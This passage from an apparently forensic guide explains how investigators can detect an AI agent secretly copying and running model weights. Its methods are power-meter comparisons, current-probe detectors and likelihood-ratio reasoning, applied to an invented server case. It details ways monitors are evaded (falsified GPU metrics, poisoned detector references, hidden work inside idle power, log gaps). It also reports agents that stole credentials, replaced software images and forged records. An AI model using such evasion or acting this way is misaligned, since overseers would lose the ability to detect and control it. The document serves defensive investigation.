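The most direct check for a false NVML reading is to compare it with a wall power meter. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports this comparison on a desktop workstation with an RTX 5080 GPU. A smart plug measured the whole computer's power once a second while a program recorded NVML's power reading for the GPU. The 49 runs produced 13,571 pairs of readings, with a median gap of 78 milliseconds between the two timestamps in a pair.

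Thirteen of the runs were ordinary workloads, including one idle run. The other 36 tried to disguise AI training. The 3,698 pairs from the ordinary runs gave this relationship:

wall power ≈ 0.97 × NVML power + 76.1 W

The root-mean-square error was 38 watts. Including the disguised runs raised the slope to 1.50, lowered the constant to 42.7 watts and raised the error to 62 watts. This happened mainly because some disguises kept the CPU very busy, which increased wall power without increasing GPU power.

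Suppose an investigator finds that NVML on this workstation showed 22 watts, its normal idle figure, while the plug measured 400 watts. The formula predicts:

0.97 × 22 W + 76.1 W ≈ 97 W

The plug's reading is 303 watts higher, about eight times the typical error. But the formula could be wrong here because the processor might have been busy. In the disguised runs that used it most heavily, everything apart from the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts. Allowing for the highest of those figures:

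400 W − 22 W − 230 W = 148 W

Even if the CPU was as busy as any in the study, about 148 watts remain unexplained. If the rest of the computer drew only the 68 to 80 watts typical of ordinary AI work, the unexplained power would be around 300 watts. The simplest explanation is that the GPU was working and NVML's figure was false.

The 230 watts is only the highest draw observed, and the workstation might be able to draw more without using its GPU. To find out, the investigator can start the machine from a trusted operating system, load the processor, memory and disks as heavily as possible, and measure the power at the plug while the GPU is idle. If the highest reading is 270 watts, the rest of the computer could not normally account for a reading of 400 watts. The investigator should also ask whether anything else was connected to the plug that night.

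If the program that read the plug ran on the suspect workstation, its log is also an in-band record, and the agent could have changed it. A smart plug is usually on the same local network, so an agent with the plug's password might be able to reach its stored history.

### Why each machine needs its own formula

The formula from this workstation would give wrong answers on most other machines. The constant depends on the processor, fans, disks and any other GPUs. The slope depends partly on the power supply's efficiency, which changes with load.

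In *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, the server's wall power rose by 349 watts when its GPU's power rose by 270, or about 1.29 watts for every watt at the GPU. An investigator who applied the workstation's slope of 0.97 would have expected a rise of only 262 watts and might have mistaken the other 87 for hidden work.

A slope below 1 is odd because power supplies lose some energy, so an extra watt at the GPU should take more than a watt from the wall. The programs that worked the GPU hardest may have used the CPU less, which would lower the slope, or the GPU's sensor may have read high. Either way, the slope of 0.97 is specific to those workloads on that computer.

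The formula also fits poorly when the machine is idle. Rahman and Tajdari measured 48 watts at the wall with the GPU at 22 watts, about half of what the formula predicts. To test a claim that the GPU was idle, an investigator should measure the idle machine separately.

The new measurements should cover the GPU when idle, lightly loaded and heavily loaded, with the CPU both idle and busy. The investigator should take them with a clean driver, because a driver that understates power would make the formula wrong. Paired readings from before the agent gained access are better, if the operator has them, because they include the machine's ordinary work.

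### The error in an honest GPU reading

A GPU's reported power can differ from an accurate meter's reading even without tampering. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and attached an external meter to those they could physically reach. They found an error of roughly ±5%, which is 35 watts on a card drawing 700 watts, whereas NVIDIA's documentation gave an accuracy of ±5 watts.

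*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) also uses the 5% figure, but for newer cards it is better treated as a rule of thumb than a guarantee. Kimpson and colleagues note in their A100 study that NVIDIA's stated 5% applies to two much older generations and that they found no published accuracy for the energy counter.

Each card's reported power followed its true power in an almost perfectly straight line, but the slope and offset differed between cards, even of the same model. A card that has always read 4% low is therefore not suspicious, but a change from 4% low to 40% low after the escalation would be.

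In a server with eight cards, each drawing 700 watts, the total error could be 280 watts if every card erred by 5% in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more typical total is:

√8 × 35 W ≈ 99 W

The timing of the readings adds another kind of error. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's cards update their power reading only about ten times a second. Yang and colleagues found that each A100 reading covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. The same is true of the H100 when a program requests instantaneous power, but its default reading is a one-second average.

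An A100's power readings can therefore miss three-quarters of a rapidly changing program's activity. In one test with a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. A disagreement over one or two readings means little, so the investigator should align the clocks and then compare averages over several minutes.

A good external meter adds very little error. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used one on the four power supplies of an H100 server, with a stated accuracy of 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. At a range of 16 amps and 250 volts, the error is about 2.3 watts for a supply delivering 1,000 watts. A household smart plug may be much less accurate, and Rahman and Tajdari do not give a figure for theirs.

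### Recognising the kind of work

An investigator can tell from total power that a GPU was busy, and from the pattern of the current what kind of work it was doing. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy with a current probe on one H200, using 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle card.

Training stands out mainly because of its last step, when the program updates the model's weights. That step mostly moves data in memory, so the GPU draws less current than during the calculations before it. The detector did almost as well with one sample in every 256, or about 39,000 a second, so a permanent installation would not need such a fast recorder.

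Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces of training that they had tried to disguise in four ways. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises. The remaining disguise mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that changes only a small set of added weights, and the detector caught between 48% and 88% of those traces, depending on the model.

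An extra rule that looked for the brief dip during the weight update raised this to at least 98%. Because the rule's threshold was set so that none of the study's genuine inference or non-AI traces would trigger it, the rule might give more false alarms on another machine. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

An agent that only wanted to use a copied model would not need to train it, but the detector could still recognise inference. That would be valuable evidence on a GPU that was supposed to be idle, but inference is normal on a GPU that serves models all day.

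In their main study, Rahman and Tajdari recognised training on nine types of GPU with 98.2% accuracy, using only NVML readings. They assumed that nobody could tamper with those readings, so an investigator can't rely on their method for the period after an agent gained root on the host.

### Checking against declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asks whether the GPU did anything other than its declared work. This is closer to what an investigator would ask about a supposedly idle card. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 and built a reference from three permitted activities: reading prompts, generating text and idling. The monitor raised an alarm when the current looked unlike any of them.

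On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference. The shortest lasted 5.1 seconds, and the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because 8.35 of those hours were idle. The monitor watched less than half an hour of permitted inference, 0.475 hours, and raised no alarms. If alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is:

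3.0 / 0.475 h ≈ 6.3 alarms per hour

The tests also used one small model with 168 million parameters, and the hidden workload was training rather than a second model answering requests. There is some indirect evidence about a hidden second model, since the monitor flagged all prompt reading when Kimpson left it out of the reference. A copied model would therefore probably stand out on a machine whose reference contained only idling, but might not on one that already served a similar model.

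An alarm does not show what the undeclared work is. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while undeclared non-AI programs ran, and the scores for those programs overlapped with the scores for training.

The greater danger is that a bad reference can keep the monitor from raising an alarm. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 five-second windows of permitted work. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to that reference made the monitor miss every window of the best-hidden training run, without causing any extra alarms on permitted work. If an agent was already using the card when the operator recorded the reference, the monitor may not flag that use.

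The investigator should therefore check when the operator recorded the reference and who had access to the GPU at the time. Several recording sessions are better than one, because a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of a single run flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. The investigator can also run known forbidden work to see whether the monitor reacts. This test work should closely resemble the permitted work, because in Kimpson's test the monitor could still detect ordinary training while it missed hidden training.

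### What the probes cannot measure

The two H200 studies are less independent than they seem, because both used the same type of probe on GPUs hosted by the same company, Amodo Design. Neither establishes how well the method works on other cards, or with one probe on several GPUs.

The probe detects only changes in current, so it cannot measure the card's power in watts or replace the wall meter in the comparison with NVML. It also missed any current through the PCIe slot, which can supply up to 75 watts, because it was clamped to the auxiliary supply cables.

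Both studies also assume somebody installed the probe in advance. For most past incidents, the only power records will cover a whole server or rack, and the pattern of one card's work is hard to recover from them.

### Models that leave little trace

*The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) measured how much power a GPU draws to keep a model loaded but idle. Filling different amounts of memory on three types of GPU changed the idle power reported by nvidia-smi by less than 0.02 watts per gigabyte, so a 28 GB model would add less than 0.56 watts.

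Opening a CUDA session, which a program must do before using the GPU, had a much larger effect because it kept the clock speed high.

| GPU | Idle with no session | Idle with a session open | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 71.8 W | 121.7 W | 49.9 W |
| A100 | 53.7 W | 80.0 W | 26.3 W |
| L40S | 35.6 W | 102.1 W | 66.4 W |

A waiting model could therefore raise an H100's power draw by about 50 watts, but so could any other program with a session open. If a legitimate program already had a session open, loading the model would add almost nothing. On a server or rack meter, changes in fan speed and other jobs could easily mask even the full 50 watts.

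Loading the model may not produce a clear power peak either. Vadari recorded an H100 that took 30 seconds to load a model of about 15 GB. For 22 of those seconds, the card stayed at idle power while the CPU prepared the data. The transfer to the GPU then took about three seconds, during which power reached only 124 watts, barely above the level where it settled afterwards.

### Hidden work on a busy or idle card

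A permitted job on the same GPU can mask the power used by hidden work. In their A100 study, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much extra computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out if someone ran the permitted job with as little energy as possible and used the saved energy for hidden work. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most the GPU could have computed in the permitted job's number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format.

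That is an upper limit and may not be achievable in practice. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 of the card's capacity. When the person checking could also rerun the permitted job under the same conditions, and other restrictions applied, the limit fell to 0.059. An investigator who has the job's program and data should therefore rerun it on a clean machine with the same type of GPU and compare the energy used.

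The limit is lower when the card should have been idle. Idle power in the study ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, depending on what the card had just been doing, and an allowance for measurement error widened the range to 41.2 watts. The cheapest hidden operation cost 0.51 picojoules, and the card's peak rate for 16-bit numbers is 312 trillion operations per second. As a share of that peak, the computation that could fit inside the idle range is:

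41.2 W / (0.51 × 10^−12 J × 312 × 10^12 per second) ≈ 0.26

This assumes that the hidden work multiplied only zeros. A real model would draw more power for the same work, so it could do less within the same power limit. Even so, a model that answers an occasional request could stay within the card's normal idle power range. The investigator can narrow that range by finding out whether the card had just finished a job and whether any program had a session open.

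### Which model ran

Power measurements do not identify which model a GPU is running. Different programs can produce the same power trace, and Gargiulo and Kulp's detector sorts workloads only into broad classes. More detailed measurements may reveal a model's structure, since Kimpson and colleagues cite research that recovered it from a GPU's magnetic emissions. But many models have the same structure and differ only in their weights, and a stolen copy matches the original in both.

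A second copy of a model could draw exactly the same power as the copy a company normally runs on the same GPU. To connect a rise in power to stolen weights, the investigator needs a record that names the files, such as the object store's read log, and timestamps accurate enough to link the file reads to that rise.

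## Weighing the records: a worked case

To connect a rise in GPU power draw to stolen weights, an investigator has to combine several kinds of record, some of which the agent could have changed. Forensic scientists combine evidence by setting out competing accounts of what happened and asking how probable each record would be under each account. This method also works for GPU records, as long as the investigator allows for what the agent could access.

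### Stating the claim

"The agent stole the model" is too vague to test. It contains at least four claims:

- someone copied the weights to the server;
- someone loaded them into GPU memory;
- someone used the loaded model to produce output;
- the agent under investigation did these things.

The later claims are not always harder to prove, since a model in use is easier to detect than one that is only loaded.

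The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, separates questions about activities from questions about offences. Experts can give an opinion on who did what, but should leave legal questions such as dishonesty to the court. A technical report should therefore use "copied" rather than "stole".

Each claim also needs an alternative that cannot be true at the same time. "The GPUs were idle" is one alternative to "the copied model ran", but an engineer might instead have been running an unscheduled test.

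### The procedure

1. Write down each claim and its alternatives.
2. Estimate how probable each possible record would be if the claim were true, and if the alternative were true.
3. Mark each source as reached, possibly reached or not reached during the period in question.
4. Allow for falsification in every source the agent reached or may have reached.
5. Treat all the sources in one control domain as a single piece of evidence, and count agreement only between domains.
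6. Word the finding according to what is left.

It is best to make the estimates before opening the records, because afterwards it is easy to decide that whatever turned up is what a guilty agent would have left. In practice the investigator will already have seen something, such as an alert. Casey's lecture slides *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (2025) address this by having the examiner first use the initial observations to form and rank hypotheses, then predict what other traces should exist if each hypothesis were true and look for them.

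The likelihood ratio used earlier for gaps in an archive also applies to each record here. It is the probability of the record if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. The record favours the claim if the ratio is above 1 and the alternative if it is below 1.

*Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002) describes a 1995 murder case in which the suspect said he had been at work. His alibi depended largely on when somebody had last configured a network device. The device took its time from a computer that the suspect controlled, and that computer also held the only log of the change. Investigators had not collected the computer, so nobody could determine whether the time was false. The alibi went unconfirmed, and the court convicted him. Idle GPU readings from a host where the agent had root have the same weakness as this alibi, because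 they come from a system that the suspect controlled.

### An invented case

Everything in this case is invented, including the probabilities.

A server has eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each. An AI agent maintains the server's software from an ordinary account and gains root on the host sometime between 01:50 and 02:05. The GPU metrics show all eight cards idle from 02:10 to 03:40, at about 70 watts each. The scheduler, which the agent could not reach, had assigned no job to the server that night. The suspected model is 140 GB in 30 files, so it needs at least two of the cards.

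| Source | Control domain | If the copied model ran | If the cards were idle | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU metrics | Host: reached | High memory use and power, unless the agent falsified them | Idle readings | Idle throughout |
| Audit log, on the host and forwarded | Host: reached for new entries | A program opening the weights, or missing entries | Routine entries | Nothing from 02:07:10 to 03:42:05, with 3,166 serial numbers missing |
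| Object-store read log | Storage account: not reached | The server reading all 30 files, unless it already had them | Usually no reads | All 30 files, from 02:11:20 to 02:13:40 |
| Switch flow records | Network: not reached | About 144 GB, including packet headers | Little traffic | 144 GB from the object store at the same time |
| BMC readings | Server management: not reached | At least two cards above idle power | About 70 W per card | Two cards at about 120 W from 02:34, then 385 W from 02:41 to 03:22 |
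| Rack power meter | Building: not reached | A rise that matches the working cards | No rise | A rise of 750 W from 02:41 to 03:22 |

The BMC counts as "not reached" because the operator had blocked the host's local connection to it, its firmware was up to date, and its list of accounts had not changed.

The object store and the switch are in separate control domains, and their records agree on the amount of data copied and the time, so no calculation is needed to establish the copying. The transfer was also within the server's capacity, since moving 140 GB in 140 seconds takes 8 gigabits per second and the server has a 10-gigabit connection.

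### Whether any GPUs were working

The power records match in the size of the increase as well as its timing. According to the BMC, power draw rose by 315 watts on each of two cards, or 630 watts in total. Earlier measurements on this server showed that each extra watt at a GPU adds about 1.2 watts at the rack, so the expected rise at the rack is 756 watts, close to the 750 watts the meter recorded.

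To turn this into likelihood ratios, the investigator looks at the 720 hours before the incident. The rack's power rose by a similar amount without a scheduled job in 14 of them. If working cards would produce a visible rise 90% of the time, the ratio for the meter is:

0.9 / (14 / 720) ≈ 46

The BMC never showed an idle card above 300 watts in those 720 hours. That doesn't mean it never happens, but with 95% confidence the rate is below about 3 in 720:

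0.9 / (3 / 720) = 216

If the cards were really idle, the meter and the BMC would both have to be misleading for unrelated reasons, such as an unscheduled job on another server and a faulty sensor. The investigator can therefore multiply the ratios to get about 10,000.

The idle GPU metrics count against this, but not by much. Let *f* be the probability that the agent would falsify them if it used the cards, and *m* the probability that honest metrics would miss the work:

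P(idle metrics | cards working) = f + (1 − f) × m

With *f* at 50% and *m* at 1%, the result is 0.505. Idle cards would almost always produce idle metrics, so the ratio is about 0.5 and the total falls from 10,000 to about 5,000. If the agent had never had root, *f* would be zero and the same metrics would have a ratio of 0.01, or 100 to 1 against the claim.

The 50% is a guess because nobody has measured how often agents falsify GPU metrics. Lowering it to 7% still gives a total of about 800, so the finding does not depend on the exact figure.

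### Why the idle readings count only once

Suppose a script on the same host also saved the output of nvidia-smi every minute, and that output shows idle cards too. Multiplying by 0.5 a second time would be wrong, because one altered driver would produce both sets of readings. For two sources A and B, the correct rule is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

If the cards were working while the metrics showed them idle, the chance that the agent had falsified the metrics is 0.5 / 0.505, or 99%. The nvidia-smi output would then almost certainly show idle cards too, as it would if they really were idle. Its likelihood ratio, given the metrics, is therefore about 0.99, so it adds almost no evidence.

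An investigator who treated ten idle metrics from the host as independent would multiply by 0.505 ten times, for a combined factor of about 0.001. The total would fall from 10,000 to about 11, and one false driver would almost clear the agent. The Forensic Science Regulator warns against this double counting and says an investigator or a court may be unable to recognise it without expert help.

### Whether it was the copied model

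The power records show that two cards were working, but they do little to show what the work was, because an engineer's unscheduled test could have drawn the same power. A second power record, even if accurate, does not help identify the work.

The object-store log is more useful. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a complete read of the model from the store that night if somebody ran it, and a 4% chance if the cards were doing something else. The likelihood ratio is then 20. The number of cards helps a little. If the model would use exactly two cards half the time, and other unscheduled work would do so 20% of the time, the ratio is 2.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 50.

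The gap in the audit log is only weak evidence that the agent ran a hidden model. Somebody probably interfered with the log, because the missing entries come to about 33 a minute, too few to blame on overload. But an agent that gained root and ran no model might also have wanted to hide how it got that access. If the gap has a 60% probability with a hidden model and 30% without one, the likelihood ratio is 2. On the Regulator's scale, a ratio between about 1 and 3 does not help to decide between two accounts. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule was about whether the gap came from tampering or ordinary causes, not whether the agent ran a hidden model.

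The model may have been loaded into memory by 02:34, since the 120 watts recorded from then match what Vadari measured on an H100 with a program's session open. The 385 watts that followed are far more than a loaded but idle model would draw. If the copied model was on those cards, somebody was using it, most likely to produce output. None of the sources recorded any output or who received it.

A ratio of 50 multiplies the odds the investigator held before looking at the storage log and the number of cards. If the investigator had put the chance that the work was the copied model at 10%, it is now about 85%. If the starting chance was 1%, it is now about 34%. Treating the ratio itself as 50-to-1 odds that the model ran is known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

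### Changing one fact at a time

| Change to the case | Two cards were working | The work was the copied model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000: established | 50: supported |
| No rack meter | 110: supported | 50: supported |
| Weights already on the server's disk | 5,000: established | 2.5: undetermined |
| BMC password stored on the host | 230: supported | 20: supported |
| All three | 5: undetermined | About 1: undetermined |

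Without the rack meter, the BMC is the only source outside the agent's reach that shows the cards working. The evidence is still good, but an unnoticed fault in the BMC would now be enough to make the finding wrong.

The copy on the local disk weakens the evidence most. Nobody would have needed to fetch the model that night, so the lack of a read would fit a hidden model as well as any other job. The investigator could still show that two cards were working, contrary to the host's own metrics, but not that they were running this model.

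A BMC password on the host lets the agent reach the BMC, so the investigator has to judge the BMC's readings together with the GPU metrics. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an agent hiding a model would falsify the metrics but leave the BMC alone, and a 5% chance that the BMC would show working cards on an idle night because of forgery or a fault. The ratio for the pair is then 5, or about 230 with the rack meter. The number of working cards came from the BMC, so it no longer helps to identify the model.

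With all three changes, the result depends on guesses about the agent's behaviour. For example, lowering the 5% to 2% would raise the ratio from 5 to 12.5. The finding should still be undetermined, because the agent had access to every source that could settle the question.

### Other suspects

The evidence so far concerns the server, not the person or program that used it. In the invented case, the only identity in the object-store log is the server's credential. The agent could have used that credential, but so could an engineer with root or a second agent on the same machine.

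Investigators have accused the wrong person on this kind of evidence before. In an intrusion case Casey describes, officers with a warrant went to a suspected hacker's home in California and found an innocent owner whose computer someone had broken into.

Shared credentials make this more likely with AI agents. OpenAI reports that one GPT-5.6 agent read ten protected rows of a Hugging Face dataset with a credential it had picked up from the message board. One agent may also plan an action that another carries out. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

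The investigator should work out what records each suspect would have left, as for each claim. An engineer would normally have connected through the company's login server, which keeps its own log. A second agent would have its own transcript. If the login server shows no session that night and the second agent had stopped at 01:30, both are less likely to be responsible, though one of them could have started a program earlier and left it running.

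The best evidence against the suspect agent would be a transcript kept outside the host, containing a command to fetch the model at about 02:11 and reasoning that explains why. Exact times may be hard to get. METR's transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so its investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

The instructions in the transcript also matter because a human administrator may have told the agent to run the model. That would change who was responsible, even though the GPU evidence would be the same.

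Without a transcript, all the records would be about equally likely whichever suspect did the copying. The report should then grade the copying as established and the agent's part in it as undetermined.

### Records of a run that never happened

Someone could also forge evidence of a run. An agent that was supposed to test a model but couldn't get it to work might invent readings to make the test look complete, much as OpenAI's agents wanted transcripts of attacks that had never succeeded. A person or another agent might forge readings to shift the blame.

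Suppose the invented case were reversed. The GPU metrics show two cards working hard from 02:41 to 03:22, but the rack meter and the BMC show no rise and the object store has no reads. With the same probabilities as before, the ratios are:

- rack meter: 0.1 / (706 / 720) ≈ 0.10
- BMC: 0.1 / (717 / 720) ≈ 0.10
- object store: 0.2 / 0.96 ≈ 0.21

Their product is about 0.002. If such false readings would appear 10% of the time when nobody had run a model, the metrics favour a run by 10 to 1. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02, or roughly 47 to 1 against a run. An investigator who trusted any record that made the agent look guilty would have reached the wrong conclusion.

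Forged log entries can contain small errors. Casey shows that an ordinary user on some Unix systems could add an invented entry, with any date, to the system log. In his example, the false entry is dated 13 April but appears between two entries from 6 May.

### Faults that look like concealment

Casey's slides list three possible explanations for a missing record: there was never anything to record, the record was lost by accident, or somebody removed it. Investigators who already suspect an agent can easily overlook accidental loss.

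In his 2002 paper, Casey examined network flow records from Yale University. In 15 minutes of a busy evening, the system lost 179,520 records and kept 206,760, a loss of 46%. At five in the morning it lost none. The losses occurred because a device that limited network traffic was holding back the records by mistake. An investigator who found no trace of a transfer that evening could have wrongly blamed an intruder for the missing records or concluded that there had been no transfer.

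Logging faults can also implicate the wrong person. In a harassment case, the system failed to record when the main suspect logged out, so the login records showed him connected for more than five days, including during one incident. A separate log showed that no programs were running under his account during that incident and that only one other session was active, which implicated someone else.

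Recovery tools also add errors. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* notes that when a file is only partly recovered, the missing piece can lead an examiner to connect things that do not belong together. This could easily happen with fragments of a deleted log.

In the invented case, the investigator should check whether other hosts' forwarded logs have the same gap. If they all stop at 02:07, a fault in the log server or network would better explain the missing forwarded entries, but not the ones missing from the host's own copy. The idle metrics may also have an innocent cause, such as an exporter that kept returning old values. The BMC and the rack meter show that the metrics were wrong, but concluding that the agent falsified them would require separate evidence.

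### Wording the findings

Four grades are enough for most reports. The numerical limits are a matter of judgement.

| Grade | Evidence needed | Example from the case |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Agreement between at least two control domains outside the agent's reach, and a ratio of at least 100 if the investigator can estimate one | "The server received all 30 files between 02:11:20 and 02:13:40." |
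| Supported | At least one source outside the agent's reach, and a ratio of at least 10 | "These records are more probable if the copied model ran than if the cards were doing other work." |
| Undetermined | A ratio between 0.1 and 10, or no useful source outside the agent's reach | "The records do not settle whether anyone received output from the model." |
| Contradicted | At least one source outside the agent's reach, and a ratio of 0.1 or less | "The BMC and the rack meter contradict the GPU metrics, which show all eight cards idle." |

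For anything other than an established finding, the report should also name the record that could have changed the grade.

Casey's 2002 paper has a similar scale for digital evidence, from C0 (wrong) to C6 (certain). The agreement between the BMC and the rack meter would be C5, "almost certain", and the GPU metrics would be C1, "highly uncertain". Nothing qualified for C6, which requires tamper-proof evidence. C4 is less suitable when an agent had root, because it covers both a single protected source and several independent unprotected ones, and several programs on a host can look independent when one agent controls them all.

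The original scale graded data rather than conclusions. Casey's 2025 version grades the evidence in light of each hypothesis. In *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*, AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha propose combining the scale with Bayesian reasoning.

Courts generally expect more cautious conclusions than the four grades express. Under the European guideline presented in NIST's *Communicating forensic findings*, experts assess how strongly the findings support one account over another, without giving an opinion on which account is true. Calling something "established" does give that opinion, so the grade suits a company's internal report better than expert testimony. For a court, the conclusion about the two working cards would be reworded to say that the evidence is "very much more probable" if the cards were working than if they were idle. The Forensic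 Science Regulator uses that phrase when the ratio of the two probabilities is in the thousands.

The Regulator also says that experts should give a precise ratio only when they have good data, and an order of magnitude when the data are limited. If any of the estimates rest on experience alone, experts should express the ratio in words. The 50% chance of falsification is not based on any data, so the figure of 5,000 should stay in the investigator's notes. The report should also say that other experts might reach quite different conclusions.

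The phrase "consistent with a hidden model" can mislead, because the same records may be equally consistent with an engineer's test. Casey advises against both vague wording such as "appears to be" and flat statements that somebody did something. "Nobody read the weights" is an inference from the fact that a search found no reads of them.

The reports on the July 2026 incident get much of this right. OpenAI writes that it confirmed agents had replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache, but "found no evidence" that another workload ran it. This wording states what OpenAI found without claiming that no other workload ran the image. It would be more useful if OpenAI had also named the records it searched and said whether they would have shown the image running.

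OpenAI also strengthened its wording as evidence came in. When two stolen credentials matched, OpenAI considered it "possible" that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same outside storage account, which OpenAI describes as "further substantiating" the connection. On the four-grade scale, this would move the connection from supported to established, because the two companies' separate records agreed on several details.

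METR is "relatively confident" that, up to and including 13 July, agents did not erase parts of their transcripts by triggering resets, because the agents had tried hard and had a long history of failures. It limits the claim to that period because it cannot rule out that they succeeded later.

Hugging Face's summary, as Schneier quotes it, counts only the actions "that we were able to recover". A GPU report can limit its findings the same way: "Between 02:10 and 03:40, the records we recovered from outside the host show two cards working."
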